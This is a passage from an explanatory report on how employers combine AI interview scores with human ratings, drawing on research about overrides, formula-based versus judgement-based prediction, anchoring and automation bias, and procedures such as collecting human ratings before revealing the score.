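This study is observational, and its main weakness is that the researchers couldn't see job offers. If a green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire counts as an exception even though the manager didn't choose to make one. But the results held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where such false exceptions are less likely.

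Another comparison covered applicants whom a manager passed over at first and hired in a later month. Those with green ratings stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired before them, though this estimate is imprecise. Compared with red applicants hired before them, passed-over greens stayed 14% longer and passed-over yellows 12% longer. These results may make the test look better than it is, because the managers eventually chose these people, and those they never hired may have been worse.

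A ban on exceptions isn't necessarily best, even if managers who make many exceptions do worse, because some managers may have valuable information. Hoffman and colleagues expect human judgement to be more useful in complex jobs. Their findings also concern a test that predicted how long people stayed in the job. An employer that has never checked its AI interview scores against any outcome has no such evidence for discouraging overrides.

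### An algorithm that overruled recruiters

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, studied more complex work. A large company hiring software engineers trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand old applications to predict from a résumé who would get an offer. The company then used it to score about 40,000 new applicants and pick out about 800 with at least a 10% predicted chance of an offer.

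Half of these 800, chosen at random, automatically got an interview. The company's screeners reviewed the other half as usual, without knowing what the algorithm had recommended. Interviewers, who didn't know about the experiment, decided who passed, and the company made an offer to everyone who did.

Many of the 800 would have got an interview anyway, so Cowgill had to isolate the people whom only the algorithm would have chosen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that all 400 people in the first half get an interview and 120 pass. Screeners interview 280 of the other 400, and 80 pass. The algorithm's 120 extra interviews produced 40 extra passes, a pass rate of 33%, compared with 29% for the people the screeners chose.

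In the real data, candidates chosen only by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass the interview and get an offer than those chosen by both the algorithm and the screeners. They were also 18% more likely to accept, and those hired were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The gains came mainly from people screeners tended to overlook, such as graduates of less prestigious universities and applicants without a referral.

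The screeners hadn't seen the algorithm's recommendations, so they weren't deliberately overruling them, but the result shows what would have been lost if they had. The experiment also only added interviews and never stopped screeners from interviewing candidates the algorithm rated poorly. It therefore supports interviewing candidates who are rated highly more strongly than it supports automatically rejecting those who aren't.

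The study covers one job at one location. The algorithm had also learned from the company's own past decisions, unlike a language model that grades answers against a rubric. The 2020 draft is unfinished and has a placeholder where the number of applicants chosen by screeners should be. Cowgill's 2023 CV still listed the study as a working paper, so its figures deserve less confidence than its careful design suggests.

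Cowgill also explains how an algorithm that learned from biased screeners could improve on them. The screeners were inconsistent and sometimes interviewed people they would usually have rejected, so the algorithm could learn from how those people did. Erratic overrides can therefore give an employer information about low scorers that it would otherwise never get. But an employer can learn the same thing more efficiently by interviewing a few low scorers chosen at random.

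### When an override is justified

A recruiter doesn't have to be better than the score on average to make good overrides, only better in the cases where they override it. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the score is right about 80% of applicants and a recruiter is right about 70%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree about whether to advance someone, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the recruiter is

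(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 37%

A recruiter who overrides the score whenever they disagree will therefore usually be wrong. But suppose the applicant also submitted a work sample that the AI never saw, and recruiters who read work samples are right 90% of the time. The chance that the override is right then rises to 69%.

A work sample justifies overriding the score because it adds information the score doesn't reflect. A reference or a recording in which the applicant corrects something the transcript got wrong can do the same. A recruiter's general impression of the interview is a weaker reason, because the AI graded the same answers and the impression may come from qualities that don't matter for the job.

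A visible malfunction is also a good reason to overrule the score. If half of the transcript is missing or the rubric covers a question that nobody asked, the score may be no better than a coin toss for that applicant, in which case the recruiter's 70% is the better guide. But many malfunctions affect more than one person. A recruiter who finds an irrelevant item in the rubric should report it so that the employer can regrade everyone, because correcting only one file leaves the other applicants with the wrong score.

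Other overrides are noise, made for reasons unrelated to how well the applicant would do the job. Cowgill cites research on how weather and sports results affect people's decisions. Hoffman and colleagues cite a case study of elite professional firms in which shared leisure activities were among the most important influences on hiring. A recruiter who gives an applicant an extra point for climbing may sincerely believe that it shows determination.

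One sign of noise is that a second person with the same file would decide differently. In Ghana, two evaluators who graded the same essay independently gave the same grade only 44% of the time, while GPT-4 gave the same grade about 79% of the time when it graded an essay again. GPT-4 can be consistent and still be wrong, but when two evaluators differ this often, many of their disagreements with any other grader will also be noise.

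Recruiters who override scores because they dislike the tool are harder to identify, since they can usually find something in the file to object to. An employer can look for recruiters who override nearly every score in one direction. This check would have shown the Ghanaian evaluators' reluctance to raise a grade, though the same pattern could also mean that GPT-4 was too generous.

When a recruiter wrongly advances a low scorer, the employer wastes an interview, but when a recruiter wrongly rejects a high scorer, the employer loses a good applicant. It therefore makes sense to let recruiters advance low scorers freely, as long as there is time to interview them, and to ask for specific evidence before they reject a high scorer.

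### Why people follow some scores and reject others

The evaluators in Awuah and colleagues' study in Ghana rejected most of the GPT-4 grades they disagreed with, while the participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment followed biased recommendations closely. The way the studies measured these responses exaggerates the contrast, because Awuah and colleagues counted overrides only after an evaluator had disagreed with GPT-4, and Wilson and colleagues did not record what participants would have chosen without the recommendation they saw.

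The order in which participants received information probably explains much of the remaining difference. The Ghanaian evaluators had to enter a grade before they saw GPT-4's, so following it meant admitting they had been wrong. Wilson and colleagues' participants could follow the AI without contradicting themselves.

The tasks also differed. Evaluators in Ghana had a rubric to defend their grade with, and they had already read the whole essay, so GPT-4's grade couldn't save them any work. Participants in the résumé experiment had little reason to disagree with the AI and could save effort by agreeing.

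Whether evaluators rely on their own judgment may depend less on their stake in the outcome than on the order in which they receive information. The Ghanaian evaluators worked for the programme or had been through it, so they probably cared who joined. But the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment earned a bonus for accuracy and still followed the stronger AI about three quarters of the time. Cowgill also reports that the company's screeners, who were filling real jobs, deferred to the algorithm when they were told its result.

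Awuah and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. This can happen even when the algorithm is still better than they are. In Ghana, the assessment day took place about a month after applications closed, so evaluators probably had no results yet to check the grades against. They could only compare GPT-4's grades with their own, and each high grade for an essay they suspected was AI-written would have looked like another mistake.

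No experiment has varied all of these conditions together, so their relative importance is uncertain. People also don't always resist AI scores when they evaluate applicants. In an earlier field experiment by Avery and other co-authors, evaluators rated women lower than men, but the gap closed when evaluators could see the applicants' AI scores.

An employer may encounter both problems in the same hiring process. Recruiters working through a long list tend to follow the score, but a hiring manager who has spent an hour interviewing a finalist already has an opinion and will probably dismiss a score that contradicts it.

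## Combining the score with human ratings by formula or by judgement

By the end of a selection process, an employer may have an AI interview score of 4 for a finalist and a rating of 2 from the hiring manager. The employer can combine these by formula or by judgement. To use a formula, it adds the inputs with weights fixed in advance, such as half each, and ranks the finalists by their totals. To use judgement, it has a manager or panel look at everything and form an overall impression. Psychologists usually call the first method mechanical and the second clinical or holistic.

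An employer that uses a formula still relies on people's opinions, because the formula includes their ratings. Even vague impressions can be useful inputs. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1941 study of electroshock therapy in which a scale added up 30 ratings of each patient, some of them highly interpretive. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for about 90% of the patients who went into remission, compared with about 52% for psychiatric staff who formed an overall view.

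### The evidence since 1954

In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that people can combine the same facts about a person by formula or by judgement, so researchers can test which predicts better. About 20 studies had already compared the two, and in all of them the formula did at least as well as the experts. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades after interviewing them and reading their test results, a personality inventory and an eight-page form. A formula that used only an aptitude test and school grades predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

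In 1996, Grove and Meehl counted 136 studies comparing predictions made by formula with those made by experts, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two methods were about equal in another 64, and the experts were clearly more accurate in eight. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues, puts the formula's average advantage at about 10%.

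The main evidence on hiring is *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues that pooled the results of earlier studies. It covers 25 samples in which researchers had combined the same information about applicants, employees or students both by formula and by judgement. The table shows how well each method predicted later outcomes.

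| Outcome | Samples | Judgement | Formula | Formula, strict estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job performance | 9 | .28 | .44 | .40 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | .36 | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | .16 | .31 | .31 |
| Academic grades | 6 | .48 | .58 | .56 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | .46 | .47 | .46 |

The strict estimate accounts for weights fitted to one group usually working less well on the next. The formula's lead disappears under this estimate for advancement and the other academic outcomes, but most of its lead for job performance remains. With a correlation of .44, the better of two randomly chosen employees has the higher rating about 65% of the time, compared with 59% for a correlation of .28.

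An employer doesn't need fitted weights to get much of this benefit. In five of the nine job-performance samples, the formula weighted the inputs equally. It beat the experts' judgement in all five, by .07 to .12.

These studies are old, and none involved a language model. Several come from assessment centres, where applicants or employees spend a day or more on exercises and tests. But the explanation that Kuncel and colleagues favour, that people weight the same information differently from one applicant to the next, would also apply to an AI interview score. A panel might excuse one finalist's poor work sample because she interviewed well, then reject another finalist for a similar work sample. A formula that copies an expert's own average weights predicts better than the expert does, so most of this variation must be noise rather than insight.

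An employer that calls the score "one input among several" still has to choose whether to combine the inputs by formula or by judgement. Some practitioners similarly say the dispute is needless because they use both methods. Grove and Meehl answer that the problem is how to combine the facts about one person into a prediction. If there is only one job, and the formula favours one finalist and the panel another, the employer has to follow either the formula or the panel.

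### People who decide with AI advice

More recent research looks at people who receive an AI's answer and then make the decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). For tasks with a fixed set of options, such as deciding whether to advance an applicant, the shortfall was 0.27.

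The average combines two very different results. When the AI alone was better than the people, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54, but when the people were better, the combination beat them by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues cite one set of experiments in which an AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds in pictures were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

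Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, analysed generative AI separately, pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Again, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the results included the AI working alone, so the second figure rests on a small part of the data. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

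Part of the shortfall in both analyses may be a statistical artefact, because the higher of two noisy results tends to be too high. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output, so the results show that people lose some of a good AI's accuracy when they combine its answer with their own. Neither analysis shows how well a formula, such as a weighted total of the two answers, would have done instead.

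If an employer keeps records of how accurate people's predictions have been, the 0.46 gain is a reason to leave the decision to those who have predicted well.

### What a second rating adds

A human rating improves a total only to the extent that it contains information the AI score lacks. With two inputs, the best possible weighted total has a correlation R with performance, where

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2·r₁·r₂·r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

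Here r₁ and r₂ are the validities of the two inputs, and r₁₂ is the correlation between them.

Suppose the AI score has a validity of .4 and a person's rating has a validity of .3. If the two are uncorrelated, R² is .16 + .09 = .25, so R is .50. But if the person rates the same transcript that the AI graded, the two will tend to agree. At a correlation of .6, R² is (.25 − .144) / .64 = .166, so R is .41, and having a person rate every transcript adds only .01 to the validity of the AI score alone.

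The next table continues the illustration and adds a plain average of the two inputs.

| Correlation between the inputs | Best weights | Plain average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | .50 | .49 |
| .2 | .46 | .45 |
| .4 | .43 | .42 |
| .6 | .41 | .39 |
| .75 | .40 | .37 |

When the AI score and the human rating correlate at .6, their plain average predicts less well than the AI score alone, and the best weights are about 79% for the AI score and 21% for the human rating. At .75, the human rating adds nothing. When the two are uncorrelated, the weights hardly matter, and even a formula that wrongly gave the human rating twice the AI score's weight would have a validity of .45.

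In practice, AI and human scores can correlate strongly enough to matter for R. They correlated at .43 in Avery and colleagues' study and at .66 in Liff and colleagues'. With the validities in the illustration, R would be .42 at the first correlation and .40 at the second.

An employer that wants its interviewers' ratings to add more to the AI score should therefore have them assess something different. A manager who runs a role play with an angry customer may be no better a judge than one who rereads the AI interview, but the role-play rating will probably overlap less with the score. The rating must still predict performance, because a random rating would also be uncorrelated with the score.

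### Counting the score twice

An input's effective weight is its real influence on the decision, which can differ a lot from its assigned weight. One simple cause is a difference in spread between inputs. If AI scores range widely while interviewers give almost everyone a 3 or a 4, a plain average will mostly follow the AI scores. If the AI scores have twice the standard deviation of the human ratings, they carry two thirds of the effective weight. Employers can fix this by standardising the inputs, which means converting each to the same average and spread before adding them.

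Standardising doesn't help when the interviewer has already seen the score. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a manager's rating is

H = 0.8S + 0.6J

where S is the AI score and J is the manager's own judgement, uncorrelated with the score. All three are standardised. The employer's policy gives the score and the rating half the weight each, so the total is

0.5S + 0.5(0.8S + 0.6J) = 0.9S + 0.3J

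The score's effective weight is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%, because it counts once directly and again as part of the manager's rating.

Changing the assigned weights can't easily fix this. If the employer dropped the score from the total and used only the manager's rating, the score would still have an effective weight of 57%. The formula would have to subtract part of the score to bring that weight down to 50%. It would be more sensible to collect the manager's rating before the manager sees the score.

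Double counting the score does the most damage when an employer has overestimated the score's validity. Suppose the score has a validity of .4 and the manager's own judgement has a validity of .3. If the manager combines the two in the best possible proportions, the resulting rating has a validity of .50. Adding the score again in a 50/50 total lowers this slightly, to .47. But if the score's validity is really only .2, the 50/50 total has a validity of .28, which is lower than the .30 of the manager's own judgement alone.

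Kuncel and colleagues point out that showing people a redundant score can improve decisions if it draws their attention away from irrelevant information. A manager who would otherwise have been swayed by a finalist's charm may give it less weight after seeing a poor grade for programming, which would make the manager's judgement more valid. An employer could get the same benefit by leaving the manager's general impression out of the formula and using only ratings against a rubric.

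### Weighing advice against private knowledge

People who combine evidence by judgement can make the same mistake. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied the information given to professional radiologists. Contextual information improved their performance on average, but AI predictions did not. The researchers found that the radiologists lost the benefit of the AI predictions because they gave them too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own information.

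Treating related pieces of evidence as independent makes people too confident when the pieces agree. Suppose half of all applicants are suitable. A recruiter reads a transcript and puts the chance that this applicant is suitable at 70%, and an AI score based on the same transcript implies 80%. If these were independent pieces of evidence, the recruiter could multiply the odds, 7 to 3 and 4 to 1, and get a chance of about 90%. But if both reflect the same good answer, the recruiter has only one piece of evidence, and the chance stays near 80%.

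The radiologists' two errors don't reliably cancel out. A recruiter who made both might ignore a good score that contradicted a first impression, and be too sure of a decision when the score matched that impression. The evaluators in Ghana seem to have made at least the first error, since they usually kept their own grades when GPT-4's were different.

In the 2023 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author, later joined the cardiologist Eric Topol in calling for a clear separation of roles, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

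An employer can also divide the skills, instead of the applicants, between AI and people. The AI could grade spoken Spanish while people grade the role play, and a formula could add the two scores. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues gives this some support, since combinations of people and AI did better where each handled different parts of a task. That finding is a correlation across very different experiments, and the researchers call for controlled tests. In their 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned separate parts in advance, too few to establish a gain.

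### The case for judgement

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument against following a formula in every case. Suppose a formula correctly gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The formula has no input for broken legs, and they are too rare for anyone to have estimated a weight for them.

Hiring has "broken-leg" cases, in which a fact the formula doesn't include justifies overriding its result. A finalist may turn out to lack a licence that the job requires by law, or the transcript may belong to someone else. These facts are decisive because anyone can check them and nobody would dispute what they imply. A manager's sense that a finalist "won't fit in" can't be checked in this way, and people could disagree about what it implies.

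Research suggests that such facts are rare. If they were common, experts with extra information should have beaten the formula in far more than eight of Grove and Meehl's 136 studies. Kuncel and colleagues also cite research in which experts' judgements contained little or no valid information beyond what a formula could extract from the same facts. These results are averages, though, so a fact that matters for one applicant in a hundred would barely affect them.

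Broken-leg cases don't justify frequent overrides. Suppose recruiters find two such cases per 100 applicants and correct a mistake each time. If their other overrides are right only 37% of the time, as in the earlier example, each adds about a quarter of a mistake on average, so eight of them cancel the benefit of the two corrections.

Employers can also write rules for familiar facts that would override the formula's result. If applicants sometimes lack a licence the job requires, the employer should check everyone's licence before adding up scores. Judgement is then needed only for facts that nobody foresaw.

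Another argument for judgement is that a person can adapt when a job changes, while a formula keeps its old weights. Kuncel and colleagues found no evidence of a formula failing for this reason. They add that totals stay useful when the weights are somewhat wrong, as in the illustration above, and that an expert who sees a change coming can revise the weights for everyone. Their evidence that jobs are stable comes from twentieth-century managers, so it is less reassuring for programmers now. But revising the formula is still better than letting each interviewer guess how the job has changed.

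One argument for judgement is that somebody should answer for a decision that affects an applicant's livelihood. A named manager can listen to a complaint and reconsider, while staff who only apply a formula may not feel responsible for the result. This is a good reason to make a named person responsible for the formula and let that person correct errors, but a weaker reason to let managers combine the inputs as they like. An employer with fixed weights can tell an applicant exactly how it reached the total, whereas a panel that formed an overall impression may not know which facts decided it.

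Many professionals prefer judgement to a formula. Kuncel and colleagues cite a 1987 survey in which only 2% of people who assessed individual candidates used purely mechanical methods. Employers can't ignore this preference, because managers who distrust a formula may adjust their own ratings until the total gives the result they want.

### Compromises between the two

The simplest arrangement is to use fixed weights with no exceptions. Human raters score what they have seen, and the employer adds their ratings to the AI score and selects the candidates with the highest totals. An employer without enough data to estimate weights can start with equal ones if the inputs are about equally valid. It can also take rough weights from published research or average the opinions of several experts, as Kuncel and colleagues suggest. The weakness is that a rare but decisive fact about a candidate, known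 as a "broken leg", has no effect on the total unless somebody planned for it beforehand.

With bounded adjustments, a person may change the formula's total by a limited amount. Kuncel and colleagues propose this but don't test it. Suppose totals run from 0 to 100 and a manager may add or subtract up to five points. The manager can then reverse the order of any two finalists less than ten points apart, by raising one and lowering the other, but can't promote a favourite from the bottom of the list.

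The argument for limiting adjustments is that small ones risk little. The table illustrates this for a total with a validity of .50 and adjustments that are uncorrelated with it. It shows the validity of the adjusted total if the adjustments are pure noise, and if they contain new information with a validity of .3. The size of the adjustments is their standard deviation relative to that of the totals.

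| Size of adjustments | If they are noise | If they are informative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | .50 | .50 |
| One fifth of the totals' spread | .49 | .55 |
| Equal to the totals' spread | .35 | .57 |

Small adjustments do almost no harm if the manager has no insight, and they capture most of the benefit if the manager has some. Large adjustments add little further benefit and can do serious harm. Given the research, a validity of .3 is a generous assumption for new information, so an employer should probably set a tight limit on adjustments.

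A five-point limit doesn't work for a broken-leg case, however. If a finalist with a total of 90 can't legally do the job, lowering the total to 85 doesn't correct the error. Such cases need an override with a written reason. The employer can require the reason to name a specific fact that a second person can check and that neither the score nor the ratings already include. The last condition prevents double counting, because a manager who has already given a low rating for a weak answer can't cite that answer again to reject the applicant.

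A determined manager can find a reason to override the formula, so requiring one is useful mainly for the record it creates. After a year, the employer can count how many overrides cited a decisive fact the formula had missed, and check how the people advanced by override performed at work. The rule is working as intended if there are two overrides per 100 applicants, but if there are 20, managers are probably using it to replace the formula with their own judgement.

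Kuncel and colleagues also suggest giving decision-makers both the formula's total and an expert's overall rating, with an explanation of any difference. This keeps all the information available, but decision-makers then have to combine two numbers in their heads, which people do badly. The researchers expect averaging several raters to help more than their other suggestions, because the noise in the raters' judgements partly cancels out. If two interviewers each have a validity of .3 and their ratings correlate at .5, the average of their ratings has a validity of .35. The second interview takes more time, so it makes most sense for finalists.

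For rare and complex jobs, an employer may never have enough hires to check its weights. Kuncel and colleagues recommend that experts make specific predictions about how each candidate will behave that can be checked later. Someone interviewing candidates for head of engineering might write that a candidate will replace the billing system within a year, or will lose two senior staff. Over several such appointments, the employer would learn whose predictions to give weight to in the next one.

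## Keeping human judgement independent and testing whether it is

A human rating adds most to an AI interview score when the rater hasn't copied the score. An employer therefore has to decide whether raters see the score before rating an applicant, afterwards, or never.

All three options have drawbacks. A recruiter who sees a score of 2 before opening the transcript will probably look for weaknesses in it. Psychologists call this anchoring, the influence of an initial figure on a later judgement. A recruiter who sees the 2 only after giving the applicant a 4 has an opinion to defend and may ignore the score, as the evaluators in Ghana mostly did. If the recruiter never sees the score, the rating stays independent, but the recruiter can't notice when the software has misgraded someone.

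### Rate, lock, then combine

An employer can avoid both anchoring and stubbornness by never asking the recruiter to weigh the score. The recruiter rates the applicant against the rubric without seeing the score, the applicant's rank or the AI-written summary, and the system then locks the rating. The employer combines the rating and the score using a rule it chose before the first interview, such as a weighted total. People discuss an applicant only if the two numbers are far apart.

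The employer also has to decide in advance how far apart a rating and a score must be to prompt a discussion. If the standardised ratings and scores correlate at .43, as they did in Avery and colleagues' study, and both follow a bell curve, they will differ by more than two standard deviations for about six applicants in 100, and by more than 1.5 for about 16. Six discussions per 100 applicants are manageable, and they will include many of the worst scoring errors.

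When the recruiter's rating and the AI score differ, a discussion should aim to find out why. If the software garbled the transcript, the employer can correct the transcript and grade it again. If nobody finds a mistake, a second person can rate the applicant without seeing either number, and the employer can average the two human ratings. The recruiter shouldn't simply move the locked rating towards the AI score, because the total would then count that score twice.

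Later interviewers should also work without the score, as the hiring managers did in the micro1 experiments. Those managers didn't even know what the researchers were testing, according to Aka and colleagues' paper, *Better Together*. Managers may reasonably want to know which skills need a closer look, so the employer can give every interviewer the same list of skills to probe, whatever the applicant scored.

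The procedure takes time because the score doesn't make reading the transcripts any faster. Employers with many applicants will still need to apply a cut-off first, and the procedure doesn't help applicants who fall below it.

Hiding the score until recruiters have entered their own ratings also fails if the score leaks. An email alert, a coloured label or the order of the files can reveal roughly how an applicant did, and reaching the human interview suggests that the score was high. Recruiters in a hurry may enter a 3 for everyone to unlock the score, which the employer can detect from how long they took and how much their ratings vary. A faulty transcript will mislead both recruiters and software unless the recruiters also check the recording.

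### Experiments on the order

*Changing the means of managerial work* (Langer, König and Busch, 2020) compared all three options in a simulated hiring task. In each of five rounds, the 122 participants, mostly students, chose a sales manager from a new set of six applicants. Each applicant had recorded a self-presentation of about a minute. One group saw an automated ranking before listening, another saw it after making a first choice, which they could then change, and a third never saw one.

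The order made little difference to the quality of the choices. In the first three rounds, participants picked one of the two best applicants 83% of the time when they saw the ranking first, 84% when they saw it afterwards and 79% when they had no ranking. These differences could easily be due to chance. By the fourth round, nearly everyone chose well. Seeing the ranking first also didn't save a significant amount of time.

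People who saw the ranking after making a first choice were more satisfied with their decisions (d = 0.46, about half a standard deviation). That may be because the ranking matched their first choice 84% of the time. Satisfaction is a poor reason to choose this order, since people would presumably also be more satisfied if the ranking matched a bad choice.

The ranking in this experiment was always right, so it couldn't mislead anyone. To learn whether seeing the score early does harm, researchers have to include wrong recommendations.

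In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) asked trainee teachers in China to read 12 classroom scenarios and choose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI recommendations they saw were correct according to a panel of experts, and half contained a deliberate but plausible error. Yan randomly assigned participants to record their own answer before seeing the AI's or to see the AI's first. The main analysis covers 148 people in these two groups.

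| Outcome | Judged first | Saw the AI's answer first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan and reason both right, misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Plan and reason both right, correct advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Judging first protected people from bad advice and seems to have lowered their accuracy by only one point when the advice was good. On these figures, it produces more right answers overall unless the AI is right more than about 94% of the time. But the one-point estimate is imprecise, and the confidence interval includes a loss of roughly 12 points. With a loss that large, judging first would be the worse choice with any AI that was right more than about 57% of the time.

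That uncertainty matters less if the employer combines the human and AI scores with a formula. People who judge first may cling to their own answer when the AI is right, but a weighted total still includes the AI's answer. Participants did sometimes change their answers after seeing advice, from wrong to right in 19.5% of cases when the advice was correct and from right to wrong in 10.3% when it was misleading.

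The study wasn't about hiring, and Yan didn't preregister the analysis. Half of the advice was wrong, which is probably far more than a recruiter would get from a decent scoring system. The study is still the best evidence here for collecting the human rating first, because it separates the effects of good and bad advice.

A less strict alternative is to put the score behind a button and let recruiters decide whether to look. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* with 80 people who judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. When participants had to ask for its answer, they did so in 26.5% of trials, and their overall accuracy was about the same as when they always saw it. They did slightly worse on the pairs the AI got right, because they often didn't ask. When they did ask, they agreed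 with the AI more than when they always saw its answer. Recruiters would probably press the button when they were unsure, which is when the score would sway them most.

There is still little evidence on timing. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of research on how people use AI advice, lists it among the questions that researchers have yet to examine properly. None of these experiments tested locked ratings and a fixed formula together in real hiring, so an employer that adopts the procedure should also test it.

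### Warnings, responsibility and training

Employers often prefer a cheaper remedy, such as telling recruiters that the software makes mistakes or reminding them that they are responsible for the decision. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested both with 93 people, 90% of them full-time students. Participants used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The researchers planted three errors for each job, so that the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title.

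Some participants were warned that similar systems had made errors and told to check the assessments. On the first job, they opened about 15 pages of detailed information, compared with about eight for those given only basic instructions. But they didn't spend more time on the applicants' pages overall, and they didn't make significantly better choices. Out of five picks for the first job, they chose an average of 4.39 suitable applicants, compared with 4.10 for those without the warning. For the second job, the averages were 4.39 with the warning and 4.46 without it. Participants who got the warning rated their own decisions more highly, so it may have made them more confident without making them more accurate.

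Other participants read that European data-protection law obliged them to verify the assessments, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons. This had no significant effect on how much they checked or whom they chose. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier research that may explain why. It found that people decide better when they have to justify how they reached a decision, but not when they have to justify its outcome. An employer could therefore ask recruiters which of a candidate's answers they based a rating on, instead of reminding them that they are responsible for the result.

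The format of the score didn't matter much either. Participants who saw one overall percentage chose about as well as those who saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The task was fairly easy, though, and everyone could open the details. Participants also had ten minutes for ten applicants, which is more time per applicant than many recruiters have, so the effects could be larger in a busy office.

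Explaining an AI's advice doesn't reliably improve people's decisions. Among the studies that Kokje and colleagues review, some found that explanations improved decisions, some found no effect, and others found that people followed wrong advice more often because the explanation made them trust it. Showing how strongly the AI favoured its answer didn't reduce reliance on wrong advice in three earlier face-matching studies.

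Letting recruiters see the system make errors looks more promising than warning them about errors. Kupfer and colleagues cite experiments on process control, such as monitoring industrial equipment, in which people who had seen the system fail during training relied on it less afterwards. They also cite a flight simulation in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Two recruiters reviewing a score together may therefore be as prone to it as one, and it is better to have them rate separately.

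Training about bias may help with a different problem, the influence of racial stereotypes on selection. Half of the participants in the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues first took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how closely people associate two ideas, in this case race and status. Taking it first increased the selection of candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes about the job by 13%. Previous experience of hiring or using AI made no clear difference, so an employer can't assume that its senior recruiters are unaffected.

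### Why an agreement rate proves little

An employer can't show that its recruiters think for themselves by reporting how often they disagree with the score. If people see an AI recommendation first and then agree with it, nobody can tell whether it influenced them or they would have made the same choice alone. For this reason, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment on how workers use AI recommendations, has participants choose before they see the AI's answer.

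Agreement can also be high by chance. Suppose the software recommends rejecting 90% of applicants, and a recruiter who never sees the scores picks 90% to reject at random. Their decisions will match the recommendations for about 82% of applicants, since both reject 81% and both accept 1%. A high agreement rate therefore doesn't show that the recruiter assessed the applicants carefully.

A low rate of agreement is no better as evidence, because recruiters may disagree with the score either because they spotted its mistakes or because they were careless. The employer needs to know what recruiters would have decided without the score, and whether they would have been right.

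### Hide the score from half of the reviewers

To find out how recruiters would decide without the AI score, the employer can hide it from a randomly chosen half of them. Both halves then shortlist candidates from comparable files.

Suppose reviewers who can't see the score shortlist 20% of low scorers, while those who can see it shortlist 4%. Seeing the score then lowers the shortlisting rate by 16 percentage points, which means reviewers drop 16 of every 20 low scorers they would otherwise have chosen. The agreement rate alone would overstate the score's influence, because reviewers who see the score agree with it on 96% of low scorers, but those who don't see it still agree with it on 80%.

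If each half reviews 200 low scorers, they shortlist 40 and 8 respectively, and the 95% interval for the difference in shortlisting rates is about 10 to 22 percentage points. This assumes that the two halves are equally strict. With only six reviewers, one lenient person could create much of the gap. A small team would do better to show each reviewer the scores for a random half of their own files, then compare that person's decisions with and without scores.

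A large influence isn't necessarily bad, because the score may have been right about all 16. To find out, the employer can send some of the low scorers whom reviewers chose without seeing the score to interviewers who can't see it either. If these applicants do as well as the others, the employer is losing good people because of the score. If they nearly all fail, the reviewers who saw the score were right to follow it.

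The result can also be close to zero. If reviewers shortlist 20% without the score and 19% with it, they are ignoring it. That keeps their judgement independent but wastes the score if it is valid.

### Advance some rejected applicants at random

The employer can estimate how many good applicants it turns away by advancing a random sample of those it would have rejected. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants reach the final interview. The employer picks 45 of the other 900 at random and interviews them along with the 100. The interviewers don't know which applicants belong to the sample.

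If nine of the 45 pass, the best estimate is that 20% of the 900, or about 180 people, would have passed. The 95% interval runs from roughly 11% to 34%, or about 100 to 300 people. Narrowing it to about five percentage points on either side would take around 250 interviews. An employer that hires all year could instead add a few such interviews each month and pool the results.

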